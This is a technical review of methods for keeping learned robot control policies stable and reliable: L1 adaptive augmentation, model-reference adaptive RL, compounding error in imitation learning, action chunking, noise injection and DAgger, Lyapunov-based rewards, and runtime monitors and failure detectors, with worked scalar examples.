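L1 adaptive control estimates the whole discrepancy between model and reality as a single disturbance, without working out which parameter changed. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Policies with L1 Adaptive Control*, add it to policies that have finished training. They write the real system as

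dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u + σ

where f and g come from the training model and σ is everything the model gets wrong.

A state predictor runs the training model from the measured state, adds the current estimate s of the discrepancy, and pulls its prediction x̂ toward the measurement:

dx̂/dt = f(x) + g(x)u + s − c(x̂ − x)

Every T seconds, an adaptation law computes a new estimate from the prediction error:

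s = −c(x̂ − x)/(e^(cT) − 1)

In the cart-pole experiments described below, c is 10 and T is 0.002 seconds, so the law multiplies the prediction error by about 495. Suppose a constant push of 1 starts acting on the scalar example. After 0.002 seconds, the prediction is off by 0.00198, and the law gives an estimate of 0.98 for the push. In general, the estimate of a constant push is e^(−cT) times the true value, so faster sampling makes the estimate more accurate.

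The last component is a low-pass filter, which passes slow changes and suppresses fast ones. For a single input whose effect has strength 1, it produces a correction v according to

dv/dt = −K(v + s)

The system receives the policy's action plus v. A constant K, the filter's bandwidth, determines how quickly the correction follows the estimate.

Unlike MRAC-RL, this scheme lets the policy respond to the system's real state. It also avoids the slow parameter drift described in the previous section, because each estimate depends only on the latest prediction error and nothing accumulates in an adaptive gain.

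### What the filter is for

The large multiplier in the adaptation law amplifies sensor noise. With the settings above, a measurement error of 0.001 shifts the estimate by about 0.5. Without a filter, that jump would go straight to the motors. In *Robust Model Based Reinforcement Learning Using L1 Adaptive Control*, Sung, Karumanchi and colleagues (2024) explain that the filter separates fast estimation from the control loop, so the estimator can run as fast as the hardware allows without making the control action equally abrupt.

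A wide filter cancels disturbances quickly but tolerates little delay. This can be calculated for the scalar example with its original policy, if the estimator is fast enough to be treated as exact:

| Bandwidth K | Largest deviation after a constant push of 1 | Delay at which the loop becomes unstable |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 0.50, permanent | 0.44 s |
| 5 | 0.11, then fades | 0.16 s |
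| 20 | 0.039, then fades | 0.063 s |
| 200 | 0.0048, then fades | 0.0077 s |

At a bandwidth of 200, the sensors, computer and motors together must respond in under 8 milliseconds. A filter that is too narrow can also fail. If the real system's growth rate were 4 instead of 1, the system would diverge under the policy alone, and the augmented loop would be stable only for K above 1.

The same calculation gives a formula for the correction:

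v(t) = −K[x(t) − x(0)] + 2K ∫(r − x) dt

This is a classical proportional-integral controller with fixed gains, so the adaptive method has reproduced the integral action mentioned in the first section. With a nonlinear model and a trained network, the integral also includes the motion that the model predicts under the policy, but the gain K is still fixed.

Ioannou, Annaswamy, Narendra and colleagues (2014), in *L1-Adaptive Control*, argued, among other criticisms, that adding the filter to standard model reference adaptive control worsens both tracking and robustness margins, and that the very high adaptation gains invite numerical instability. Annaswamy also co-wrote the two papers on MRAC-RL and AC-RL, while Naira Hovakimyan, one of the developers of L1 control, co-wrote both L1 papers discussed here. Hovakimyan and other supporters of the method hold that the filter makes fast adaptation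 safe, and Sung and colleagues cite tests on a subscale NASA aircraft and a Learjet as support.

The scalar example supports part of each position. The filter does reduce tracking accuracy. Against a disturbance that oscillates at 10 radians per second, a bandwidth of 20 leaves 45% uncancelled and a bandwidth of 200 leaves 5%. An adaptive gain that had reached its correct value would cancel a parameter error completely at any frequency. But the designer can calculate the delay limit in advance from K, and it does not change, whereas the drifting gain in the previous section eventually crossed its limit without warning. For a frozen policy on hardware with known delays, a predictable limit seems worth the lost accuracy, whether or not the result counts as adaptive.

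### Disturbances that the actuators cannot cancel

The correction can cancel only a matched disturbance, meaning one that enters the system where the actuators act. Suppose a cart drives on a conveyor belt moving at 0.1 metres per second. The motor controls the cart's acceleration, which the policy sets to −x − 2v, where x is the cart's position relative to its target and v is its velocity relative to the belt. The cart comes to rest 0.2 metres from the target. The state predictor detects the belt's motion, but L1 augmentation changes nothing, because the acceleration already matches the model and the motor can't directly change how fast the belt carries the cart.

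A policy trained in a simulator that includes the belt could learn to aim 0.2 metres to the other side. Unmatched disturbances therefore need a different plan, which the inner loop does not produce.

Cheng and colleagues found this pattern in simulations of a quadrotor flying to a target. The augmented quadrotor flew close to the ideal path when two propellers lost up to half their effectiveness, or when its mass and inertia were two to five times their original values. Augmentation also helped in horizontal wind, but the flights stayed visibly off the ideal path because a quadrotor must tilt before it can push sideways.

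The cart-pole experiments, in which a moving cart must swing up a pole and balance it, gave similar results. The augmented policy consistently succeeded with a cart six times heavier than in training, or with a pole a third of its original length. A shorter pole also causes some unmatched disturbance, so the policy can evidently tolerate a moderate amount. In a test with random changes to several parameters at once, it failed in two of ten scenarios, both with large changes to the pole's mass.

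### L1 augmentation on hardware

Cheng and colleagues also used a Pendubot, a two-link arm with a motor only at the first joint, which must swing both links upright and hold them there. They trained policies with three methods: PILCO, which learns a probabilistic model of the arm from little data; soft actor-critic, which learns without a model; and soft actor-critic with domain randomisation, which varied the motor strength and both link masses during training.

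The real arm ran under six conditions: no change, a motor command cut to half strength, added weights, two combinations of weaker commands and added weights, and a rubber band that pulled hardest near the upright position.

| Policy | Conditions passed alone | Conditions passed with L1 |
|---|---|---|
| PILCO | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Soft actor-critic | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Soft actor-critic with domain randomisation | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

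Domain randomisation did nearly as well without an inner loop, but it was harder to train, and widening the parameter ranges further produced worse policies. In simulation, when motor strength fell to 30%, below the 50% minimum used in randomised training, the randomised policy's performance dropped sharply, while the ordinary policy with L1 lost only a little. The two methods combine well because randomised training can prepare a policy for unmatched changes and the inner loop can cancel matched ones.

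The filter trade-off also appeared on the real arm. The randomised policy already reacted strongly to errors, and adding L1 at the usual bandwidth of 150 risked large vibrations in the upright position. The researchers therefore lowered the bandwidth to 100 for the test with no changes.

The estimator settings were also a compromise. With c at 150 and T at 0.005 seconds, the formula for a constant push gives an estimate of only 47% of its true size. This estimate is less sensitive to noise than it would be with c at 10, but it leaves about half of the push for the policy to handle, so the arm's success did not depend on near-perfect cancellation.

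### When the training model is itself learned

Cheng and colleagues assume the designer can write down f and g. In model-based reinforcement learning, however, the model is often a neural network that keeps changing as data arrive. The L1 equations also require the model's output to depend linearly on the action, and a neural network's output may not. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, Sung and colleagues found that a network restricted to this linear form failed to learn the dynamics at all.

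The algorithm keeps the unrestricted network and computes a linear approximation of it in the action, around a recent action. Whenever the approximation differs from the network by more than a chosen tolerance, the algorithm computes a new one. After the first sampling interval, the error in the estimated discrepancy is at most twice this tolerance plus a term that shrinks as the sampling time gets shorter. This result assumes that the network's own error is bounded, which nobody can guarantee in a real environment.

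Sung and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks under three noise conditions, with L1 active during both training and testing. It raised the average score in 14 of the 15 comparisons with METRPO, an established model-based algorithm. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Without noise, for example, the HalfCheetah score rose from 2,367 to 2,589, with standard deviations of about 1,270 and 960.

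A separate test is closer to correcting a frozen policy. The researchers trained METRPO without noise or L1, then added random noise to its actions and switched L1 on only for testing. In a swimming task, the average score rose from 251 without L1 to 331 with it, and the standard deviation fell from 130 to 6. When the noise was on the sensors instead, the score fell from 338 to 331 with L1. This is consistent with the design, because the estimator cannot distinguish a false measurement from a real disturbance.

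Sung and colleagues acknowledge that the augmented system's performance still depends on the underlying algorithm. If METRPO does poorly on a task, L1 cannot do it well on its own.

### When the training model is the wrong target

An inner loop can also work hard to remove a change that would have helped. Take the plant dx/dt = a x + u, and let the cost be the total of x² + u² over time, starting from x = 1. A policy trained with a = 1 uses u = −2.41x, which is optimal for that plant. The table gives the cost when the real value of a is different, assuming that the inner loop reproduces the training behaviour perfectly:

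| Real value of a | Original policy | Original policy with inner loop | Optimal policy for the real plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.24 | 4.47 | 4.24 |
| 1 | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.41 |
| −2 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

When the plant is harder to control than the training model, the inner loop recovers nearly all of the lost performance. When a is −2, the plant returns to zero without any control, and faster than the training model did under its policy. The inner loop uses control effort to slow the plant down, so the cost is nearly twice the optimum and higher than the 0.25 that would result from applying no control.

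The controller developed by Annaswamy and colleagues converges to the action that reproduces the reference behaviour, which is generally not the best action for a damaged plant. They acknowledge this limit and leave the choice of a better reference to future research.

Borghesi, Bosso and Notarstefano (2024), in *MR-ARL*, let the reference model change as the controller learns, for linear plants with a quadratic cost like the one above. Their method, model reference adaptive reinforcement learning, runs these steps continuously:

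1. Estimate the plant's unknown dynamics from its motion.
2. Compute the optimal feedback gain for the estimated plant.
3. Build a reference model from the estimated plant and that gain.
4. Use an adaptive controller to make the real plant follow the reference model.
5. Add a small varying signal, called dither, that supplies the persistent excitation needed for learning.

Step 4 keeps the system stable while the estimate is still wrong. The gain from step 2 is optimal only for the estimated plant and could destabilise the real one, so the adaptive controller adds feedback to compensate for the difference. As the estimate improves, this extra feedback fades to zero, leaving only the optimal policy.

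Borghesi and colleagues prove that the policy converges to the optimum and that the closed loop stays stable throughout, provided the estimate changes slowly enough and the gain computation runs fast enough. The proof does not require an initial stabilising policy. The journal version (2026) also lists guarantees against measurement noise, mild nonlinearity and slowly changing parameters.

One demonstration of the method uses a simulated electric motor with unknown electrical resistances. In the harder test, the motor heats from 20 to 100 degrees Celsius over ten minutes, and its speed changes for about a minute of that time. During the speed change, the estimate is far from the true value and the supposedly optimal gain is likely to be destabilising, but the adaptive controller keeps the tracking error bounded. The estimate recovers once the speed stops changing.

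MR-ARL's dither never stops, so the state keeps moving by an amount that depends on the dither's size. The algorithm also requires exact knowledge of how the inputs affect the plant. A broken propeller changes this effect, so MR-ARL as it stands could not replace AC-RL in the propeller test. It also needs measurements of the full state, but *On-Policy Data-Driven Linear Quadratic Optimal Control of SISO Systems* (Bosso, Borghesi and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement for plants with one input and one output.

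## Training a policy so that its errors do not grow

The inner loops in the previous section correct a policy after training, but a designer can also train the policy to need less correction. When the reference is a set of expert demonstrations, the simplest method is behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to predict the expert's action from the state. The cloned policy can still fail in use, even if its errors are tiny on the states the expert visited.

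An expert controls the plant from the first section, x(t+1) = 1.1 x(t) + u(t), by applying the planned action minus 0.6 times the tracking error. If every demonstration starts on the reference, the tracking error is always zero and the recordings contain only the planned actions. These recordings are equally consistent with an expert who corrects deviations and one who ignores them.

Suppose a clone copies the planned actions with an error of up to 0.01 per step. If it happens to have a gain of 0.2, the loop multiplies deviations by 0.9, and the copying errors add up to at most 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1. If its gain is zero, the loop multiplies deviations by 1.1, and after 50 steps the total can reach 0.01 × (1.1^50 − 1)/0.1, or about 11.6. This growth, called compounding error, would not show up in tests on held-out demonstrations, because both clones do equally well on the expert's states.

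### Incremental stability

A loop is incrementally stable if any two of its runs converge when they receive the same inputs. In the exponential version, two runs x and x′ with inputs u and u′ satisfy

|x(t+1) − x′(t+1)| ≤ C ρ^t |x(1) − x′(1)| + C Σ ρ^(t−k) |u(k) − u′(k)|

where the sum runs over steps k from 1 to t, C is at least 1 and ρ is below 1. The first term is the fading effect of different starting states, and the sum is the fading effect of past differences in input. With C = 1, ρ = 0.9 and inputs that differ by 0.01, the sum never exceeds the 0.1 calculated above.

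If the plant and the clone together form an incrementally stable loop, copying errors cannot compound. But the designer usually knows only that the plant is stable when the expert controls it, and a close copy of the expert can still destabilise it.

### What demonstrations alone can guarantee

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove how severely a policy's errors can grow. They compare the policy's error in use with the error a good learner can achieve on the expert's own states. The horizon, H, is the number of steps in the task.

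| Plant | Method | Error in use, relative to error on the expert's states |
|---|---|---|
| Stable, both alone and with the expert | Any that returns a simple policy | At least 1.05^H in the worst case |
| Possibly unstable alone, stable with the expert | Any that learns only from demonstrations | At least 2^H in the worst case |
| Possibly unstable alone, stable with the expert, with well-spread demonstrations | Cloning with a smooth policy | At most proportional to H, plus a small term for gaps in coverage |

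All three results leave out constant factors, and the growth in the first two rows stops at a ceiling. A simple policy responds smoothly to the state, has no memory, and adds either no randomness or randomness that does not depend on the state. An ordinary network trained to minimise squared error usually fits this description.

Over 100 steps, 1.05^H is about 130. Under the much harsher 2^H bound, an error of one in a million grows to about 1 after 20 steps. This bound applies even to policies with memory and to offline reinforcement learning, which learns only from recorded data. The proof requires a state with many dimensions, roughly 30 for a 20-step task.

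Demonstrations are well spread if the expert's states fill a solid region with a smooth probability density. The data then include the expert's responses to deviations in every direction. If the expert always follows the same thin path, the data lack these responses no matter how many times the demonstration is repeated.

These are worst cases over families of problems, so they do not predict how a given robot will behave. Errors can also compound because the learner cannot represent what the expert does. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) studies learners that see less of the state than their expert does, and suggests that this mismatch may matter more than a shortage of data.

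### Two plants with identical demonstrations

The proof for stable plants uses two plants that look the same in the demonstrations but need opposite corrections. With one choice of its parameter, the first plant is

x₁(t+1) = 1.25 x₁ + 0.375 x₂ + u₁
x₂(t+1) = −0.375 x₁ + 0.5 x₂ + u₂

and the second is

x₁(t+1) = −0.9375 x₁ + 0.375 x₂ + u₁
x₂(t+1) = 0.5 x₂ + u₂

Both systems settle to zero without any control. Each has its own expert, but when x₁ is zero, both experts choose u₁ = −0.375 x₂ and u₂ = 0, which keeps x₁ at zero and halves x₂ at every step. If all the demonstrations near the target start with x₁ at zero, the two sets are identical.

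A smooth clone that matches them must act roughly like u₁ = a x₁ − 0.375 x₂ near the target, where the data do not determine a. The second term cancels the effect of x₂ on x₁, and that effect had kept the first plant stable on its own. The clone therefore multiplies x₁ by 1.25 + a on the first plant and by −0.9375 + a on the second. These multipliers differ by 2.1875, so at least one has an absolute value of 1.09 or more, and x₁ grows on that plant.

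A policy that does nothing would be safe on both plants, but it would not copy the expert. The construction creates the first small error by adding a separate region of states where the expert follows a complicated curve. The learner cannot recover that curve exactly from any finite number of demonstrations, and its error there pushes x₁ away from zero.

More complex policies can avoid this problem. A policy with memory could observe one transition, identify the plant and choose the right correction, which is a simple form of adaptive control. A policy could also choose randomly between the two corrections. In a one-dimensional version of the problem, a coin flip at each step has a 50% chance of removing the deviation completely, but a run of wrong choices makes it much larger.

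### Why discrete actions are easier

Suppose a clone playing a board game picks a different move from the expert once in 10,000 steps. It then follows the expert exactly in at least 99.5% of its 50-step games. Ross and Bagnell used similar reasoning in 2010 to show that error grows at most polynomially with the horizon.

A learned policy almost never chooses exactly the right continuous action. Simchowitz and colleagues give the example of learning a curve from n noiseless samples. The learner can get within about 1/n of the curve, but in the worst case it should expect to match the curve exactly only at the sampled points. Every step therefore adds a small error, and no run stays exactly on the expert's path. Language models choose from a finite set of tokens, so the continuous-action theorems do not directly apply to them. However, their usual training method, teacher forcing, also shows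 them only correct preceding text.

### Cloning, diffusion and chunks in simulation

Simchowitz and colleagues turned their construction into a benchmark, using a milder version of the first plant in four dimensions. They trained each policy on 8,192 demonstrations, ran it from 80 starting states for up to 32 steps, and measured the largest deviation in the direction that the expert keeps at zero.

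Plain cloning with a squared-error loss had significant compounding error. A diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random sample, did better. Diffusion policies that executed chunks of 4 or 8 actions at a time did better still, and their error did not grow exponentially.

During training, the plain clone's error on held-out demonstrations fell, but its deviation when it controlled the plant rose. Random actions caused larger deviations at first but eventually beat every learned policy, because the plant was stable by itself and the deviations did not accumulate. The benchmark is built to be hard, so this ranking is better evidence about why errors grow than about how large the problem is on real robots.

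### A tracking controller underneath

The easiest way to keep errors from growing is often to change what the policy's actions represent. For example, many robot policies output a target position for the hand, and a fast conventional controller moves the joints to bring the hand there.

Suppose the policy for the scalar plant outputs a target c, and the low-level controller applies u = −0.6x + 0.5c. The plant then obeys x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 0.5c(t). The difference between two runs with the same targets halves at every step, so the plant with its controller is incrementally stable. If the targets are wrong by up to 0.01, the state ends up wrong by at most 0.01.

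This arrangement needs good position sensors and actuators with spare force, and it gives the policy less direct control over forces. Errors can also still grow, because targets that depend on the state create a second feedback loop. If the clone responds to a deviation x with a target of 3x, the deviation doubles at every step even though the low-level controller works perfectly.

### Executing actions in chunks

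An action-chunking policy observes the state, predicts several actions and executes them before it uses another observation. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer et al., 2025) proves that sufficiently long chunks prevent errors from compounding exponentially if the plant is incrementally stable without feedback. Each chunk must contain the actions that would stabilise some model of the plant, but that model can be wrong. Under these conditions, the error when the policy runs is at most a constant times its error on the demonstrations, for any horizon. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the constants that describe the plant and policy.

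The faulty clone above shows how this works. Suppose it wrongly expects its response of 3x to halve the deviation at each step. It plans targets of 3x, 1.5x, 0.75x and so on. Each row below gives the deviation at the end of one chunk, as a multiple of the deviation at its start:

| Actions executed per chunk | Deviation multiplier per chunk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 0.10 |

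When the clone predicts one action at a time, it keeps observing an unexpectedly large deviation and increasing it. With chunks of four or more actions, the planned targets shrink and the low-level controller brings the state back, though the deviation still briefly doubles at the start of each chunk.

Experiments by Zhang and colleagues fit this account. They trained policies to imitate a deterministic expert with access to the full state on a simulated task in which a robot arm assembles a tool rack and hangs a tool on it. They varied how many actions the policies predicted at once and how many of those the robot executed as a chunk before the next prediction. Executing slightly longer chunks greatly improved success, while predicting more actions without executing them helped much less. Success fell again when the chunks were long. At 20 actions per second, the robot gets no feedback for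 1.6 seconds while executing a chunk of 32 actions.

Without a stabilising layer, chunking can hurt performance. In HalfCheetah, the running task from the previous section, the policy controls the joints without a tracking controller, and chunking made it perform much worse.

Executing chunks of actions without interruption may be only one way to stop a policy from reacting to its own latest mistake. A later paper, *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), tests policies that act on old observations but recompute their action at every step. These policies perform about as well as chunked ones, and the paper's theory predicts the same reduction in compounding error for both.

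The stability assumption is also doubtful in practice. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) examines how an action error develops in a chunked system. The error clearly shrank from only a few states, and growth was common wherever the measurement was conclusive. The paper concludes that neither continuing a chunk nor replanning can be relied on to correct errors if the policy did not learn to recover from them in training.

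The main drawback of chunking is delayed reaction. *DREAM-Chunk* (2026) explains that random disturbances move the system away from the path the chunk assumed, so the chunk's later actions no longer suit the system's state. At 20 actions per second, if a person bumps the robot's arm just after a chunk of eight actions begins, the robot will not respond for 0.4 seconds. *Improving Generative Behavior Cloning via Self-Guidance and Adaptive Chunking* (2025) proposes a compromise in which the robot continues a chunk while new predictions agree with it and replans when they do not. This requires running the policy at every step, so chunking no longer saves computing time.

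### Adding noise during data collection

The 2^H result implies that if the plant is unstable on its own, the only remedy is different data. One way to collect such data is noise injection, which adds random disturbances to the expert's actions as the system executes them but records the actions the expert intended.

In the scalar example, the noise pushes the state off the reference, and the recordings now pair each deviation e with a correction of −0.6e. A clone can learn the gain from these pairs. The estimate can be rough because any gain between 0.1 and 2.1 keeps the loop stable.

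Zhang and colleagues recommend mixing noisy demonstrations with clean ones. They assume that the plant and policy are smooth and that the expert forms an incrementally stable loop with the plant. Under these assumptions, the policy's total squared deviation in use is at most a constant times T/σ² times its squared copying error on the mixture, where T is the number of steps and σ is the size of the noise. Larger noise tightens the bound, up to a limit set by how sharply the plant and policy curve.

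Clean demonstrations are necessary because noise in many dimensions is almost never close to zero in all of them at once. Suppose the expert returns the system to its target in one step. With noise, nearly every state recorded after that step is some distance from the target, so a cloned policy can match the expert's actions in all of those states and still act wrongly at the target.

This method needs less excitation than adaptive controllers, which require persistent excitation to identify every parameter. The policy's imitation errors enter through the same actuators as the noise, so the noise produces the most data in the directions where those errors would grow fastest. It produces little data in directions it can barely disturb, but this matters little because the errors can barely disturb those directions either.

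Zhang and colleagues added noise of about 0.4 to each of the expert's actions on HalfCheetah, which has six actions ranging from −1 to 1. Performance improved when the recordings kept the expert's intended actions and collapsed when they kept the noisy ones. In these experiments, training on a single round of noisy data did about as well as methods that repeatedly consult the expert.

The drawback of adding noise is that it disturbs a working system. Zhang and colleagues limited the noise on a simulated humanoid because stronger noise made it fall and cut the recordings short. They also caution that equal noise in every direction may not suit highly dexterous robots. A surgical robot or a passenger aircraft would tolerate even less noise.

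### Querying the expert on the learner's own states

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, collects the expert's corrections in the states that the learner actually reaches. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes the cycle:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits.
2. Ask the expert for the correct action in each of those states.
3. Add the new examples to the training data.
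4. Retrain the policy and repeat.

In the scalar example, the clone with no gain drifts off the reference, and the expert labels each deviation with the correction the clone failed to make. DAgger trains on the deviations that the learner's own mistakes produce, so designers don't have to guess which deviations will matter, as they would with noise injection. Expert feedback during training also helps when the expert is noisy. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) proves that any method restricted to offline demonstrations can then suffer error that grows exponentially with the horizon.

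DAgger takes a great deal of expert time and involves some risky driving by unfinished policies. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that human experts also find it hard to give corrections when control keeps switching between them and the policy, because the system starts to oscillate. In a variant called HG-DAgger, the expert takes over only when the system enters an unsafe state, then hands control back. *Physical AI* also describes ThriftyDAgger, in which the robot requests help in unfamiliar states, where several trained policies disagree, and in risky states, where it estimates a low chance of finishing the task.

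On the simulated humanoid, Zhang and colleagues found that DAgger could do worse than simple noise injection because the early policies performed so badly. A policy that immediately falls over collects many labels for falling and few for walking. It makes sense, then, to try noise first and use DAgger for the failures that remain, though Zhang and colleagues leave open how much DAgger's repeated queries add.

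### Rewards built from Lyapunov functions

When a task has a reference trajectory but no expert to supply actions, reinforcement learning can train the policy by rewarding it for following the trajectory. A standard tracking reward depends only on the size of the error, so a robot returning to its reference gets the same reward as one moving away from it with an error of the same size.

*CLF-RL* (Li, Olkin and colleagues, 2025) adds a reward for convergence. A control Lyapunov function (CLF) is a Lyapunov function that some available action can always make decrease fast enough. The paper's function V is a weighted sum of squares and products of the errors in position and velocity for the robot's centre of mass, pelvis, moving foot and arms. One reward term is largest when V is zero, and another penalises the policy whenever V falls more slowly than a chosen rate λ.

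For the scalar example, let V = e² and require it to fall by at least half at each step. A gain of 0.6 reduces V by 75%, so there is no penalty. A gain of 0.2 reduces V by only 19%, so training penalizes the policy even though its error is shrinking.

Li and colleagues trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to walk in simulation, using reference gaits from either a simple pendulum model or a full model of the robot. The policy does not need the reference gait at run time. On the real robot, a backpack of up to 3.55 kilograms barely changed how well the policy followed speed commands. A policy trained with a conventional hand-designed reward drifted off course under the heavier load and hit a table. The policy trained with reference gaits also walked a quarter of a mile outdoors without failing.

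The conventional policy in the backpack test lacked both the Lyapunov terms and a reference gait, so the test does not show the effect of the Lyapunov terms alone. A simulation that removed only the convergence term gives a fairer comparison. With the term, the robot held its commanded speed more accurately once it was moving steadily, but it responded to changes about as well without it.

Olkin, Compton and Ames (2026), in *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the optimal policy for such a reward is exponentially stable near its target. In the basic version, each step costs βV plus a penalty for slow convergence, and each later step counts δ times as much as the one before, with δ below 1. The proof has three steps:

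1. Assume that some controller can reduce V by at least the fraction λ at every step. It never pays the penalty, so its total discounted cost is at most βV/(1 − δ(1 − λ)).
2. The optimal policy's total cost, J, cannot be higher than that. Since every step costs at least βV, the current step must account for at least the fraction 1 − δ(1 − λ) of J.
3. J equals the current step's cost plus δ times the value of J at the next state. The next J is therefore at most (1 − λ) times the current one.

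So J is itself a Lyapunov function. With λ = 0.5, J falls by at least half at every step. If also V = e² and δ = 0.99, the deviation e after k steps is at most 1.41 × 0.71^k times its starting value.

The rewards used in practice also penalise effort, which can weaken the guarantee. With λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.99, the proof fails once the stabilising controller's effort penalty can be as large as its tracking cost. If the closed loop responds smoothly, a policy that stays within a fixed distance of the optimal one keeps its deviation within a band, but reinforcement learning is not guaranteed to find such a policy.

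The theorem also does not yet cover walking. It applies to systems that settle at a point, but a walking robot repeats a cycle, and its velocity jumps each time a foot lands. Olkin and colleagues leave foot impacts and the limits of neural networks to future work. In simulation, their G1 robot converged from standing to a steady gait, which supports the method but does not prove stability.

Earlier work on legged robots suggests how a proof might handle impacts. *Chasing Stability* (2025), which applies the same kind of reward to humanoid running, cites results showing that fast enough convergence between footfalls can offset the destabilising effect of each impact. If each footfall tripled V, for example, the controller would have to reduce V by more than two thirds before the next one.

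## Detecting deviation and handing over to a backup controller

Few stability proofs for trained policies cover a neural network on real hardware, so engineers also monitor the system while it runs. They must decide what to measure, how large a reading counts as a deviation, how to respond to one, and when to return control to the learned policy.

If the task has a reference trajectory, the tracking error is the natural quantity to measure, and a threshold can be based on the size of the expected disturbance. In the scalar example with gain 0.6, the error stays within 0.02 under pushes of up to 0.01. A lasting error of 0.03 therefore means that an assumption is wrong, perhaps about the disturbance or the plant's growth factor.

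### Tubes around the reference trajectory

A tube is a region around the reference trajectory that the state cannot leave while the assumed bounds hold. If the scalar loop starts on its reference, the tube extends 0.01 to either side after one step, 0.015 after two and 0.0175 after three, and never more than 0.02.

That tube assumes a fixed gain. A designer can also calculate how closely the actuators could hold the state to the reference if they used their full range. Take the plant dx/dt = x + u + w with a reference of zero and an action u between −0.5 and 0.5. At the upper edge b of the tube, the controller applies its full inward action against the largest outward disturbance w, so the edge moves at b − 0.5 + w. If w is at most 0.3, the edge never leaves the reference. If w can reach 0.6, the edge follows 0.1(e^t − 1) and is 0.3 from the reference after 1.4 seconds.

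Cao and Coogan, in *Trajectory Tracking Runtime Assurance for Systems with Partially Unknown Dynamics*, compute such tubes for plants with several state variables. They use mixed monotonicity, which separates the influences that raise a variable from those that lower it. Suppose x₁ changes at the rate x₂ − x₃, where x₂ lies between 0 and 1 and x₃ between 0.2 and 0.5. The upper edge of x₁ changes at the rate 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the lower edge at 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. Each variable has two edges, so a single simulation with twice as many variables as the plant gives the whole tube.

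They tested the method on a simulated multirotor that had to land in an unknown horizontal wind that varied with altitude. The procedure repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the wind from the observations so far, with upper and lower bounds that hold with a chosen probability.
2. Plan a reference trajectory from the current state to the landing site, assuming that the wind matches the estimate.
3. Compute the tube from the wind bounds and the limits of the motors.
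4. Fly until an edge of the tube is 0.3 from the reference in any variable, then observe the wind again and go back to step 1.

The trigger depends on the predicted worst case, so it can fire while the multirotor is exactly on course. At first, with few wind observations, the tube widened quickly and the system could not guarantee a safe landing. Further observations on the way down narrowed the bounds until it could guarantee one. Each recalculation took 0.08 to 0.2 seconds, and the simulation needed one every 0.75 to 2 seconds.

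Cao and Coogan prove that, with the chosen probability, the state stays within 0.3 of the reference. But each new reference starts at the multirotor's current state, so the theorem limits the distance from the latest reference, not from the original one. Near buildings, a designer would have to check the tube around every new reference for collisions. The proof also assumes that recalculating the reference takes no time.

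### Detecting slow drift with a cumulative sum

A slow drift can stay inside the tube for a long time, because each error is no larger than ordinary noise. A cumulative-sum detector adds up errors that keep the same sign. After each error e it computes

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + e(t) − k)

and raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold. The allowance k is usually half the drift that the designer wants to catch, and it pulls the sum back toward zero in normal operation. A second sum with the signs reversed catches drift in the other direction.

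In this made-up sequence, the errors average zero for five steps and 2 centimetres from step 6 onward. The allowance is 1.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 1 | −3 | 3 | −2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The largest single error is 3 both before and after the drift begins, so no threshold on individual errors would separate the two periods. The cumulative sum does separate them if its threshold is high enough. A threshold of 2.5 raises the alarm at step 8 and a threshold of 5 raises it at step 10, but a threshold of 1.5 gives a false alarm at step 3.

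A standard approximation describes the same trade-off over long runs. It assumes independent, normally distributed errors and a drift of one standard deviation:

| Threshold, in standard deviations | Average steps between false alarms | Average steps to detect the drift |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 119 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 338 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 938 | 10.3 |

Raising the threshold by one standard deviation makes false alarms about three times rarer and adds two steps of delay. At ten readings per second, a threshold of 5 produces a false alarm about every minute and a half. A threshold of about 11.8 reduces this to one a day, but the drift then takes 2.4 seconds to detect. In a feedback loop, large errors also tend to follow one another, so false alarms will be more frequent than the approximation predicts.

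### Failure detectors for robot policies

Many robot tasks, such as folding a towel, can be done well in many ways, so they have no single reference trajectory. Researchers instead build monitors that compute a failure score from what the robot observes or plans to do, and raise an alarm when the score gets too high.

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, a method that trains the score on successful runs only. It sets the threshold by conformal prediction, which turns scores from past runs into a limit with a known error rate. In a simple version, a designer records the highest score in each of 19 successful runs and uses the largest of these as the threshold. Another successful run under the same conditions is as likely as any of the 19 to have the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 20. FAIL-Detect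 changes the threshold during the task because normal scores change too.

Xu and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. Guessing would give 50%. The best detection score for each setting averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on a two-armed robot that folded towels and cleaned up spills. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because a user would have to choose a score before knowing which one works best. The most consistent score measured how unlikely the robot's observations were compared with those from successful runs.

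They also tested STAC, an earlier method that samples 256 possible action sequences at every step and checks whether they agree with the previous batch. In nearly all the simulated settings, its alarm came, on average, after a successful run would have finished. It also needed 1.45 seconds of computation per step, compared with about 0.04 for the FAIL-Detect score.

On the real robot, most detectors had the opposite problem when the towel was crumpled or a new colour. With thresholds calibrated in familiar conditions, they flagged too many runs, at times nearly all of them, including successes. Recalibrating on successful runs from the new conditions helped, but that requires collecting those runs first.

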